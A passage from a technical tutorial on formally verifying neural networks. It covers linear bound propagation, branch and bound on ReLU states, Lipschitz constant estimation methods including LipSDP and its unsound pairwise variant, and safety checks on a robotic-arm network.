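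Merging can lose a lot of precision. In the example, the two hidden nodes have output weights of 1 and −2, so the merged weight ranges from −4 to 2. The merged node can take values up to 1.5, so the output range becomes [−6, 3], which is wider than the range from interval arithmetic on the original network.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on an ACAS Xu network. Without merging, the commercial solver Gurobi returned no answer for this network. They tried 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 merged nodes, chose at random which nodes to merge, and repeated each setting 30 times. More merged nodes gave tighter output ranges, but the solving time rose sharply. With two merged nodes, the upper limit on the output varied by a factor of 2 depending on the grouping. Random grouping is a weak strategy, and grouping nodes with similar weights would probably do better.

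### Bounding the linear programs without a solver

Linear bound propagation uses the same triangles but replaces the solver with substitution. The best-known version is CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. To bound an output from above, CROWN starts with the output's formula in terms of the last hidden layer. It replaces each node that has a positive coefficient with a line above the ReLU, and each node that has a negative coefficient with a line below it. It repeats this backwards through the layers until the formula contains only the inputs.

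In the example, z₁ has a positive coefficient, so the upper edge of its triangle, 0.75(x + 1), takes its place. The coefficient of z₂ is −2, which calls for a line below the ReLU. Any line αp with slope α between 0 and 1 will do, and here p = x, so

f(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2αx = 0.75 + (0.75 − 2α)x.

The maximum over the interval from −1 to 1 is 0.75 + |0.75 − 2α|. Only this last step takes an absolute value, so contributions can cancel before it.

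| Slope α of the lower line | Upper limit on f |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |

Every row gives a valid bound, but a slope of 1 does worse than interval arithmetic. CROWN sets the slope to 0 or 1 depending on which node bound is further from zero. Here they are equally far, so the rule doesn't determine the slope. Its successor, α-CROWN, treats the slopes as variables and improves them step by step. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimization can stop at any time. The best slope here, 0.375, gives the same limit of 0.75 as the linear program. When the node bounds are fixed, choosing the best slopes is the dual of the triangle program, so by linear programming duality both have the same optimal value.

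*BaB-prob* (2025) explains that the node bounds can come from interval arithmetic or from applying the same substitution to each pre-activation. Stable nodes need no replacement lines. Most of the computation is matrix operations that run in parallel, which suits graphics processors (GPUs).

*GEAR* (2026) applies linear bound propagation beyond neural networks, in a GPU-based solver for general nonlinear optimisation problems with bounded, continuous variables.

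### Splitting on node states

Branch and bound can remove the error introduced by the triangles, which linear programs and optimised slopes cannot, if it splits on node states instead of dividing the input set. It treats the two states of an unstable node as separate subproblems and splits further nodes wherever the bounds are still inconclusive. Once every unstable node has a fixed state, a linear program gives the exact answer, so the method is complete for ReLU networks if it solves these final programs. The number of subproblems can grow exponentially, but the bounds usually settle many of them early.

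In the example, splitting on the second node is enough to find the exact output range. If the node is active, x lies between 0 and 1 and the first node is active too, so f(x) = 0.5 − x, with the range [−0.5, 0.5]. If it is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0, and the output equals that of the first node, whose pre-activation now lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The triangle for these new bounds gives the range [0, 0.5]. The union of the two ranges is the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5].

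The split tightens the upper limit only if the program also updates the first node's bounds. With the old bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, the node's triangle still allows an output of 0.75 at x = 0, which belongs to both subproblems. Recomputing all node bounds after every split takes a lot of computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses a faster update that removes parts of the domain outside a subproblem using linear constraints. In the example, the constraint x ≤ 0 would cut the interval [−1, 1] to [−1, 0].

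*Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that linear bound propagation bounds each node independently and has no direct way to pass on the constraint that a split adds. When the second node is inactive, x can't be positive, but the substitution gives f(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 1), and maximising this over the original interval still gives 1.5. For a node in the first hidden layer, one could shorten the interval, but a split deeper in the network constrains a complicated function of the inputs.

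The solution in β-CROWN is a Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the constraint into the quantity being bounded. Since x ≤ 0 in this subproblem, −m·x is nonnegative for any multiplier m ≥ 0 (the β in the method's name), and adding it keeps the bound valid:

f(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − m·x = 0.75 + (0.75 − m)x.

Setting m = 0.75 lowers the limit from 1.5 to 0.75. The same method bounds the first node's pre-activation by 0.5. This bound makes the triangle smaller, and a multiplier of 0.5 then gives the exact limit of 0.5. The program optimises the multipliers and slopes together.

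Cutting planes can reduce the number of splits. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real state of the network satisfies but some states of the relaxation violate. In the example,

z₁ ≤ 0.5(x + 1) + 0.5z₂

holds for every x from −1 to 1. It rules out the state x = 0, z₁ = 0.75, z₂ = 0, which gave the linear program its upper limit of 0.75. With this inequality, the linear program returns the exact range without any split. Finding such an inequality is easy for two nodes but hard for thousands.

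Ehlers used a different search. A satisfiability solver, which handles yes-or-no variables, chooses node states, and a linear program checks whether they are compatible. If they aren't, the program looks for a small set of states that causes the conflict, so the solver can avoid that combination. In the example, the second node can't be active while the first is inactive, since this would require x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −0.5. In a larger network, one such conflict can rule out a huge number of combinations.

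Current verifiers combine most of these techniques. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN jointly optimises the bounds of intermediate layers and outputs, handles splits with β-CROWN, and adds cutting planes from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. It also includes GenBaB, which extends splitting to activation functions other than ReLU. GenBaB can split the range of a tanh node, for example, but each piece is still curved, so no finite number of splits makes the relaxation exact. The verifier still needs a Gurobi licence for certain benchmarks, which suggests that bound propagation hasn't entirely replaced conventional solvers.

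Researchers are still studying how to choose which node to split, as *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) shows. BaB-prob also applies splitting on pre-activations to probabilities, a problem that Boetius and colleagues approached by dividing the input set.

### Choosing which nodes to refine

An alternative to splitting is to approximate the activation functions of selected nodes more closely. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, approximate each activation function by a polynomial plus an error margin. They start with straight lines everywhere. If the resulting output set touches the unsafe region, they raise the degree of the polynomials at selected nodes and compute the set again. They represent the sets as polynomial zonotopes, which need not be convex and which preserve the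 dependence between nodes through the network.

A node is worth refining if its approximation error is large and strongly affects the output. Ladner and Althoff therefore multiply the error margin by the node's sensitivity (the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the node's value, combined into one number). They evaluate the sensitivity at a random input. An unrepresentative input may lead to a poor choice of nodes to refine but can't make the result unsound, because the sensitivity only guides the refinement.

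We can apply the same rule to the triangles in the example, whose maximum heights are 0.375 and 0.5. Multiplying these heights by the absolute values of the output weights, 1 and 2, gives 0.375 and 1, so the second node comes first.

Ladner and Althoff compared six rules on random networks with logistic activation, ten of each depth. With two weight layers, the product of error and sensitivity gave the tightest output set for 1 network, while the error alone did so for 5. With four or more weight layers, the product was best for at least 8 of the 10 networks at each depth. In a deep network, a small error near the output can matter more than a large one near the input, and the error alone does not reflect this.

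Refining all the nodes in a layer usually worked better than refining selected ones. The highest polynomial degree in a layer determines how many terms the set needs, so raising the other nodes to that degree adds no terms. Ladner and Althoff keep the tightest bounds for each node from all previous rounds, since each round's bounds are valid. On deep networks, their method was up to a thousand times faster than a simple version that refined every node each time and didn't reuse bounds.

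They then tested a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 200 nodes. They chose ten images whose labels straight-line approximations could prove correct when each pixel could change by up to 0.012, then raised this limit until the approximations failed. Refinement still proved all ten labels correct, in 48 seconds on average, at reported limits ranging from 0.0125 to 0.0257. Because of how the images were chosen, these results show how much refinement can add but not how often it would succeed on images in general.

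## Bounding the rate of change instead of the values

One can bound how fast an output changes across the input set, instead of bounding the values of nodes, and multiply that bound by how far the inputs can move. This requires one run of the network at a centre c, and a lower and upper bound on the output's derivative with respect to each input.

Suppose input j can move by up to rⱼ from c, and let mⱼ be the largest absolute value that the bounds allow for its derivative. Then every output in the set satisfies

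F(c) − (m₁r₁ + … + mₙrₙ) ≤ F(x) ≤ F(c) + (m₁r₁ + … + mₙrₙ).

This holds because the change in output along the straight line from c to x equals the average slope times the distance, and the average slope must lie within the bounds on the slope. The kinks of a ReLU network don't affect this, because the output is continuous there.

The excess in this range depends on how far apart the derivative bounds are. Let vⱼ be the gap between the two bounds for input j. Move every input to the end of its interval where the larger slope would push the output up. The output must then rise by at least (mⱼ − vⱼ)rⱼ for each input, so the computed margin exceeds the true one by at most

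v₁r₁ + … + vₙrₙ.

With smooth activation functions, halving the cell's width roughly halves both the gaps and the radii. The excess therefore shrinks with the square of the width, whereas the excess of interval arithmetic usually shrinks only in proportion to the width.

### The recursion for derivatives

Liu and colleagues compute the derivative bounds with interval arithmetic, following the chain rule from the inputs to the outputs. For each layer they keep two matrices, G_low and G_high, with one row per node and one column per input. An entry bounds the derivative of that node with respect to that input. Both matrices start as the identity, since each input changes at rate 1 with itself and at rate 0 with the others. Each layer then takes two steps:

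1. The derivatives of the pre-activations lie between W⁺G_low + W⁻G_high and W⁺G_high + W⁻G_low, where W⁺ and W⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight matrix. Biases drop out.
2. The activation function multiplies each row by its slope, which lies between two nonnegative numbers λ_low and λ_high. To get the new lower bound, multiply a positive entry by λ_low and a negative one by λ_high. The new upper bound uses the opposite choices.

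One first computes the node bounds, then derives the slopes from them. A ReLU has slope 1 if it is active throughout the cell and slope 0 if it is inactive throughout. If it can switch between the two within the cell, λ_low is 0 and λ_high is 1. For tanh the slope is 1 − tanh², so it is largest where the pre-activation is closest to zero and smallest where it is furthest from zero.

In the earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], both nodes can change state, so each node's slope lies between 0 and 1. With output weights 1 and −2, this bounds the derivative of f to [−2, 1]. The true slope is 0 up to x = −0.5, 1 from there to x = 0, and −1 after that, so it stays within [−1, 1]. A slope of −2 would need the second node to be active while the first is inactive, which no input can produce.

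The output at the centre is 0.5 and the steepest slope allowed is 2 in absolute value, so the output lies within 0.5 ± 2, or [−1.5, 2.5]. Interval arithmetic gave [−2, 1.5]. Both ranges are valid, so their intersection, [−1.5, 1.5], is also valid and is tighter than either. Even with the true slopes, the range would still be loose, at [−0.5, 1.5], because the formula allows the output to rise at full slope in both directions from the centre.

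### Small cells and large ones

Bounding the slope gives a tighter range than interval arithmetic when the interval is cut into ten cells of width 0.2. In nine of the cells, neither node changes state, so the slope is a known constant and the range is exact. In the remaining cell, from −0.6 to −0.4, the slope lies between 0 and 1, which gives [−0.1, 0.1] instead of the true [0, 0.1]. The union over all ten cells is [−0.5, 0.5], exactly the true range. Interval arithmetic on the same cells gives [−0.7, 0.7].

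The bounds improve because, when every slope is known, the recursion multiplies the weight matrices together, and positive and negative contributions cancel before the method takes absolute values. The earlier network of 16 rotating layers, whose computed box was 256 times too long on each side, has the identity matrix as its derivative. Once the node bounds establish that all its nodes stay active, derivative bounds give its exact output range.

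For ReLU networks, the excess does not shrink with the square of the width in a cell that contains a kink. For a cell of radius r centred at x = 0, the computed range of f is [0.5 − r, 0.5 + r], while the true range is [0.5 − r, 0.5]. The excess is r, so it shrinks only in proportion to the cell's width.

Xiang and colleagues' small tanh network shows the squared rate. The table gives the half-width of the range computed for the network's second output on squares centred on (0.5, 0.5).

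| Radius δ | Interval arithmetic | Derivative bounds | Four runs at the corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.144 | 2.217 | 1.194 |
| 0.1 | 0.462 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| 0.05 | 0.232 | 0.137 | 0.122 |

Between the last two rows, the excess over the corner runs falls by about half for interval arithmetic, from 0.219 to 0.110, and by almost three quarters for derivative bounds, from 0.059 to 0.015.

On the full square, derivative bounds do slightly worse than interval arithmetic, which uses the fact that a tanh node can't output more than 1. Multiplying a slope bound by a large radius ignores this limit.

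Derivative bounds can tighten the output range with little extra computation. If the bounds for an input exclude zero, the output is monotone in that input, so its minimum and maximum occur where that input is at an end of its interval. On the square with δ = 0.1, the derivative with respect to the first input lies between −2.703 and −2.031, so it is enough to bound the output on the two edges where that input is 0.4 or 0.6. This tightens the range from [0.335, 0.939] to [0.361, 0.901].

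The other refinement uses the steep slope only where it can occur. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, add up the bound over growing distances from the centre:

|F(x) − F(c)| ≤ ∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt,

where L(t) is a Lipschitz constant for the region within distance t. In the example, L(t) is 1 up to t = 0.5, because the first node stays active that close to the centre, and 2 beyond it. The integral is 1.5, so the range shrinks from [−1.5, 2.5] to [−1, 2]. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues divide the distance into 30 steps and use the constant at the outer end of each, which keeps the result sound.

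### FastLip and RecurJac

FastLip, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, applies this kind of interval recursion to ReLU networks and converts the result into a Lipschitz constant. It is very fast, but its intervals widen with depth, as interval bounds on values do. According to Zhang and colleagues, it gives useful robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers.

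The RecurJac algorithm keeps some of the cancellation that interval arithmetic loses. It usually works backwards from the output. Suppose it has already established that an output never falls as a certain hidden node's value rises. To maximise the derivative with respect to an input, that node should then have its steepest slope if its weight from the input is positive, and its flattest if the weight is negative. With the slope fixed accordingly, RecurJac can multiply together the weights on either side of the node. Treating a whole layer this way leaves the same problem with one layer fewer, and RecurJac repeats the procedure. For nodes whose effect on the output could have either sign, it uses interval arithmetic instead.

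A small network shows the gain. Let x range from −0.5 to 0.5, with the hidden nodes

z₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and z₂ = ReLU(1 − x),

and the output y = ReLU(z₁ + 0.9z₂ − 1.9). Both hidden nodes are always active, so y equals ReLU(0.1x) and its slope is 0 or 0.1. Working backwards with intervals, the output's derivative is between 0 and 1 with respect to z₁ and between 0 and 0.9 with respect to z₂. Since x raises one and lowers the other, the bounds become [−0.9, 1]. RecurJac notes that neither derivative can be negative and combines the weights first, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which gives [0, 0.1]. (The forward recursion of Liu and colleagues is also exact here, but loses the cancellation in other networks.)

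RecurJac also works with tanh and other activation functions that have a bounded, nonnegative slope. For a network with L layers, it needs at most L times as much computation as FastLip. On a ten-layer image classifier with up to 2,048 nodes per layer, computing one Lipschitz constant on a single processor core took 10.5 seconds with RecurJac and 2.4 seconds with FastLip. Forward versions of RecurJac, which are sometimes slightly tighter, took between one and five hours because they track thousands of inputs instead of ten outputs.

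Zhang and colleagues report local Lipschitz constants up to a hundred times smaller than FastLip's, but a more modest gain in certified robustness. The average radius within which no change to the input could produce the runner-up label rose from 0.0180 to 0.0226 for a three-layer digit classifier, and from 0.042 to 0.074 for a four-layer classifier with adversarial training.

### The exact Lipschitz constant

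*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) finds the steepest slope with a mixed-integer program called LipMIP. LipMIP encodes the network's forward calculation, which is all that computing exact output ranges requires, and also the backward calculation of the derivative. The binary variable for each node's state also switches that node's contribution to the derivative on or off. The FastLip recursion provides the bounds that this encoding needs.

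In the example, the derivative is a₁ − 2a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the states of the two nodes. Interval arithmetic allows a₁ = 0 with a₂ = 1. LipMIP rules out this combination by tying both variables to the same x, and it returns the true constant of 1.

Computing the exact rate of change requires care at the kinks, where the input to a ReLU is zero. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Standard software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so it reports a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this error can't occur if the kinks of different nodes cross only as generic surfaces do, which holds for almost every choice of weights.

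They also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network. LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 gives a linear program, LipLP, whose answer is also an upper bound.

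Comparing the other methods' bounds with the exact constant shows how loose they are. Jordan and Dimakis used networks with three hidden layers of 20 to 30 nodes. One set distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s and was examined on small regions where each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The other set had ten inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1. The table shows each method's average time and excess over the true constant. LipSDP is a semidefinite program explained below.

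| Method | Time, digits | Excess, digits | Time, ten inputs | Excess, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |
| LipLP | 0.23 s | 39% | 0.03 s | 362% |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | 63% | 0.001 s | 388% |
| LipSDP | 21 s | 114% | 2.7 s | 39% |
| Product of matrix norms | under 0.001 s | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% |

The ranking changes with the size of the region. FastLip and LipLP benefit when a small region fixes the states of many nodes, but they lose this advantage over a large region, where few states are fixed. LipSDP computes one constant for all inputs, so it gains nothing from a small region. It also uses the Euclidean norm, while this comparison uses the infinity norm, so its figures include the loss from converting between the two.

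Sampling was a poor substitute. The largest slope at randomly chosen points was 42 per cent below the true constant on the digits, and a constant that is too low gives an unsound output range. CLEVER, which extrapolates from such samples, estimated the constant 37 per cent too low on the digits and 28 per cent too high on the ten-input networks.

### LipSDP

The semidefinite program comes from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It compares two arbitrary inputs and uses only one fact about each activation function, that its slope between any two points lies between known limits. Let Δp be the difference between the two pre-activations of a ReLU node, and Δz the difference between its outputs. Since the slope lies between 0 and 1, Δz lies between 0 and Δp, and so

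Δz(Δp − Δz) ≥ 0.

Each node contributes one such inequality. LipSDP searches for nonnegative multipliers that combine these inequalities into a proof that the squared output change is at most ρ times the squared input change, and it minimises ρ. √ρ is then a Lipschitz constant for the network. The proof requires that a certain matrix have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. This constraint makes the problem a semidefinite program, which is convex, like a linear program.

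For f, both pre-activations change by Δx, and the best multipliers are 4 and 8. Writing Δf = Δz₁ − 2Δz₂, they give the identity

4Δx² − Δf² = 4Δz₁(Δx − Δz₁) + 8Δz₂(Δx − Δz₂) + (2Δx − Δz₁ − 2Δz₂)² + 2Δz₁².

No term on the right can be negative, so |Δf| ≤ 2|Δx|. LipSDP therefore returns 2, the same bound as the interval recursion, while the product of matrix norms gives √2 × √5 ≈ 3.16. The inequalities describe each node separately, so they can't exclude the impossible slope of −2.

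Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron has one per node. LipSDP-Network, the most accurate, adds a multiplier for every pair of nodes, which is justified because all nodes share the same activation function.

LipSDP-Network is unsound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample to the lemma behind it, and the example network provides another simple one. As x rises from −0.5 to 0, both pre-activations rise by 0.5. The inequality for the pair then requires both outputs to change equally, but the first rises by 0.5 and the second stays at 0. With this constraint, the program would certify a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to 0 for ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), even though this function rises from 0 to 0.5 over the same interval. The other two versions don't use pairs, so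 they remain valid.

This error still appears in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review that uses the set of multipliers from the 2019 lemma. Anyone implementing LipSDP from the review's description should keep only the multipliers for individual nodes.

LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 500 nodes and 735 seconds with 3,000 nodes, so its running time grew much faster than the number of nodes. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' Lipschitz constants. This took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 layers of 100 nodes each, but multiplying the constants ignores any cancellation between blocks.

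Later work has mainly reduced the computation needed to solve the program. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that each layer connects only to its neighbours to replace the one large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks. The method also has a setting that adds pairs of nodes for tighter estimates, and the counterexample applies to that setting. Other researchers have rewritten the program so that simple iterative algorithms can solve it. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews these efforts and concludes that LipSDP methods in general still scale much worse than the product of matrix norms.

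A Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs also gives loose bounds on outputs over small cells. In the Euclidean norm, the corner of a cube with n inputs is √n times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. For an image with 784 pixels, the margin is therefore 28 times what it would be if only one pixel changed. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a semidefinite program to bound the constant around one input. It adds constraints that describe ReLUs more accurately, and a test on the dual program that can confirm when the bound is exact. The programs become intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first builds a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

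### Using second derivatives

A Lipschitz constant records how steep the network can be but not in which direction it slopes. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, use the actual slope at the centre and bound only how much it can change. By Taylor's theorem,

F(c + d) = F(c) + g·d + ½ dᵀH d,

where d is the displacement from the centre, g is the vector of derivatives at c, and H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) at some point between c and c + d. The linear part is exact. If one can bound H over the cell, the last term has known limits, and they shrink with the square of the cell's width.

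The excess from interval bounds on the first derivative shrinks at the same rate as the Taylor bound's, but the Taylor bound has a smaller constant. In one dimension, suppose the derivative differs from its value g at the cell's center by at most h times the distance from the center. On a cell of radius r, the derivative bounds then give a margin of |g|r + hr², while the Taylor bound gives |g|r + ½hr².

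For the second output of the small tanh network, bounding the second derivative separately at each hidden node gives half-widths of 1.908, 0.262 and 0.126 on the three squares in the earlier table. The smallest half-width, 0.126, is within 4 per cent of the one from the corner runs. On the square with δ = 0.1, the bound on the output is [0.360, 0.884], compared with [0.335, 0.939] from first derivatives alone.

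Networks with several layers need more work, because second derivatives of later layers depend on first derivatives of earlier ones. Sharifi and Fazlyab bound the first derivatives with a formula that needs no solver. It splits each activation function into a straight line and a remainder. The straight lines pass through the network as ordinary matrix products, so their contributions can cancel, and only the remainders need a product of norms. In f, each ReLU is half its input plus a remainder with slope between −½ and ½. In the infinity norm, the two parts contribute ½ and 1½, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 2. The plain product of norms gives 3.

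Sharifi and Fazlyab show that their Taylor bounds are always tighter than a Lipschitz bound on a small enough input set. For larger sets, they use branch and bound to divide the input set. The method needs activation functions with two continuous derivatives, such as tanh, which rules out ReLU. Some earlier tools for neural network controllers also use Taylor approximations, but they approximate each neuron separately and propagate the errors through the network. Approximating the whole network at once can in principle reduce the wrapping effect.

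### Two copies of the network

A Lipschitz constant covers changes of any size. If the only question is how far the output can move when the inputs move by at most δ, one can ask it directly, for every starting point at once. An output is (δ, ε)-globally robust on X if

‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ δ implies |F(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ ε for all x and x̂ in X.

If the changed input must also stay in X, the smallest such ε is the largest value of the maximum sensitivity over X. Katz and colleagues proposed computing it by encoding two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with x̂. A mixed-integer program can then maximise the difference between their outputs. This is exact, but it doubles the number of binary variables.

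Relaxing the program is fast but nearly useless if we relax each copy separately. For f, the triangles allow the upper copy to output 0.75 and the lower copy −0.5 at x = 0. The computed difference is then 1.25, even when δ is 0 and the two copies must be identical.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, solve this by adding the differences as variables at every hidden node. Let Δp be the difference between a node's two pre-activations and Δz the difference between its two outputs. For a ReLU, Δz always lies between 0 and Δp, whatever the pre-activations are. If Δp lies between l and u, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u and l < u, then

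l(u − Δp)/(u − l) ≤ Δz ≤ u(Δp − l)/(u − l).

These two lines replace the triangle for the second copy. They tighten as δ shrinks because l and u also tighten. LipSDP starts from the same fact about Δz but expresses it as a quadratic inequality that holds for changes of any size.

In the example with δ = 0.1, the new relaxation limits the output difference to 0.2, while the true limit is 0.1. The 0.2 bound holds around every centre, so it applies to every cell in a grid. With ten cells of radius 0.1, running the network once at each centre and adding a margin of 0.2 on either side gives the output range [−0.6, 0.6].

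Wang and colleagues go through the network in order and solve small optimization problems for each node. Each problem covers only the last few layers and uses the bounds already computed for earlier nodes. The number of problems grows in proportion to the number of nodes. They keep the exact encoding for a limited number of nodes, those with the largest possible relaxation error. On their two-input example, relaxing the copies separately made the range of output differences 10.9 times too wide, compared with 1.38 times for the interleaved relaxation.

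The experiments covered networks that predict fuel consumption, with δ = 0.001, and digit classifiers, with δ = 2/255. Exact values of ε were available only for the four smallest networks. For the others, the table gives the largest change found by an attack on the dataset's inputs, which is a lower bound on the true ε. The table shows only one of each digit classifier's ten outputs.

| Hidden nodes | Time, Reluplex | Time, exact program | Time, interleaved | Exact ε or lower limit | Certified ε |
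|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 (exact) | 0.0657 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 (exact) | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 (exact) | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| 1,416 | – | – | 4.8 h | 0.347 | 0.578 |
| 3,872 | – | – | 3.3 h | 0.453 | 0.874 |
| 5,824 | – | – | 3.5 h | 0.519 | 1.521 |

Where the exact value was known, the certified value was 13 to 40 per cent too high. On the largest network, it was almost three times the lower limit found by an attack. Some of that gap may come from the attack, which searches only near images in the dataset and can miss the worst input.

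A bound that holds for every input is useful when the inputs are not known in advance. Wang and colleagues considered a simulated car that keeps its distance from the car in front. A network estimates the distance from a camera image, and the controller is safe if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. They certified that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 changes the output by at most 0.0568. Adding 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error gives 0.1298, which is within the limit.

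In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of that size, the error never exceeded 0.14. With changes of up to 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17 per cent of the simulations became unsafe. The 0.0730 figure is the worst error on a dataset, not a proven limit, so the safety argument depends on the network being no less accurate on other images.

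## Turning an output range into a safety verdict

A safety check compares the computed outputs with the outputs that are acceptable. Xiang and colleagues do this in their Algorithm 3, which takes a network F, an input set X and a set S of acceptable outputs:

```
SafetyVeri(F, X, S)
    choose δ and find all cells that touch X, with centres x_1, …, x_N
    for each centre x_i
        if x_i is in X and F(x_i) is not in S
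            return UNSAFE
    Ỹ ← OutputReach(F, X)
    if Ỹ lies entirely inside S
        return SAFE
    otherwise
        return UNCERTAIN
```

The algorithm runs the network at the centres first because a single unacceptable output settles the question before any bounds are needed.

"Safe" is a sound answer because Ỹ over-approximates the network's output range on X. The algorithm answers "unsafe" only when it has found an input in X with an unacceptable output. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input, so the answer is sound even if the bounds are wrong.

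The algorithm checks that each cell's centre xᵢ belongs to X because a cell at the edge of the input set can have its centre outside it. Take the one-node network y = max(0, 10x − 9), with x between 0 and 0.94 and a highest acceptable output of 0.45. The largest reachable output is 0.4, so the network is safe. Ten cells of radius 0.05 cover the input set, and the last has its centre at 0.95, where the output is 0.5. The algorithm would wrongly return "unsafe" without the check, but instead returns "uncertain" because the last cell's output box runs from 0 to 1, which extends above 0.45. If that cell is trimmed to the part inside X, from 0.9 to 0.94, interval arithmetic gives outputs from 0 to 0.4, which proves safety.

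The verdict is "uncertain" when Ỹ extends beyond S but every centre in X gave an acceptable output. Either some input between the centres gives an unacceptable output, or the bounds are too loose.

### What to do when the answer is "uncertain"

Xiang and colleagues illustrate this in Example 2 with their small random network. The first input ranges from −1 to 2 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6. An output is acceptable if its first coordinate lies between −3.7 and −1.5. With δ = 0.1, the method divides the input region into 15 cells and returns "uncertain", but with δ = 0.05 it uses 60 cells and returns "safe".

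For example, in the cell centred on (0.5, 0.5), the first output is −3.138 at the centre. With the margins given earlier, the output box extends down to −3.862 when δ = 0.1, which is below the limit, but only to −3.493 when δ = 0.05.

Checking all 15 cells this way shows that only five have boxes that cross a limit, so the other ten need no more work. Four of the five, whose centres have first coordinates from 0.3 to 0.9, have boxes that reach below −3.7. The fifth, whose centre has first coordinate 1.9, has a box that reaches above −1.5.

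One option is to search the five cells for a counterexample, by running the network at their corners or by following the slope of the output towards the limit. The first output is about −1.75 at the corner (2, 0.4) and about −3.29 at (0.35, 0.6), both acceptable. Finding a counterexample would change the answer to "unsafe". Failing to find one wouldn't prove the network safe, but it would suggest that the bounds are too loose.

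Another option is to cut each of the five cells into four smaller ones. This gives 30 cells in total, half as many as in the uniform grid that Xiang and colleagues used. The bisection algorithms described earlier automate this choice.

The bounds can also be tighter. Ordinary interval arithmetic on the original 15 cells puts the first output between −3.53 and −1.66, which proves safety without splitting any cells.

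The search is a sensible first step because it takes little computation and may settle the question. If it doesn't, using smaller cells is easier when the network has few inputs, and tightening the bounds is easier when it has many. These remedies may never produce a verdict if a reachable output lies exactly on the limit, because even a tiny overestimate puts the bounds past it. The remaining options are then to relax the requirement slightly or use an exact method.

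### The robotic arm

Xiang and colleagues' main case study is the robotic-arm network, which predicts the two coordinates of the arm's end from its two joint angles. The network has one hidden layer of five tanh nodes and a linear output layer.

Xiang and colleagues divide the joint angles into three zones. The normal working zone covers the training angles, from 75 to 105 degrees. Joints occasionally enter a buffer zone, which widens the range to 60 to 120 degrees. The third zone is everything beyond that, and they assume that physical limits or design rules keep the arm out of it. The network must be safe in both the working and buffer zones, and three quarters of their combined area lies outside the training data. A predicted position is acceptable if its first coordinate is between −14 and 3 and its second is between 1 and 17.

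With δ = 0.05 radians, the algorithm returned "uncertain", and the 5,000 harmless simulations described at the start could not change that verdict. With δ = 0.02 radians, the algorithm returned "safe".

The output range that Xiang and colleagues computed for the arm in 2020 comes closest to a limit in the second coordinate, where the lowest possible prediction is 2.84 and the lowest acceptable one is 1. If they used the same trained network, every prediction is at least 1.84 inside the limits.

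The proof shows that the network's predicted position is acceptable for every pair of angles between 60 and 120 degrees, but not that the prediction is correct. A network that predicted the point (−5, 8) for every pair of angles would pass the same test, no matter how the arm actually moved.

A conclusion about the arm itself would need a limit on the network's prediction error across both zones. If each predicted coordinate were always within 1.84 of its true value, the real end point would be acceptable too. Xiang and colleagues give no such limit, and errors are probably largest in the buffer zone, where the network had no training data. Basic trigonometry gives this arm's true position from its angles and segment lengths without the network, so the example is more a test of the verification method than a safety case for a machine.

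### Requirements that compare two outputs

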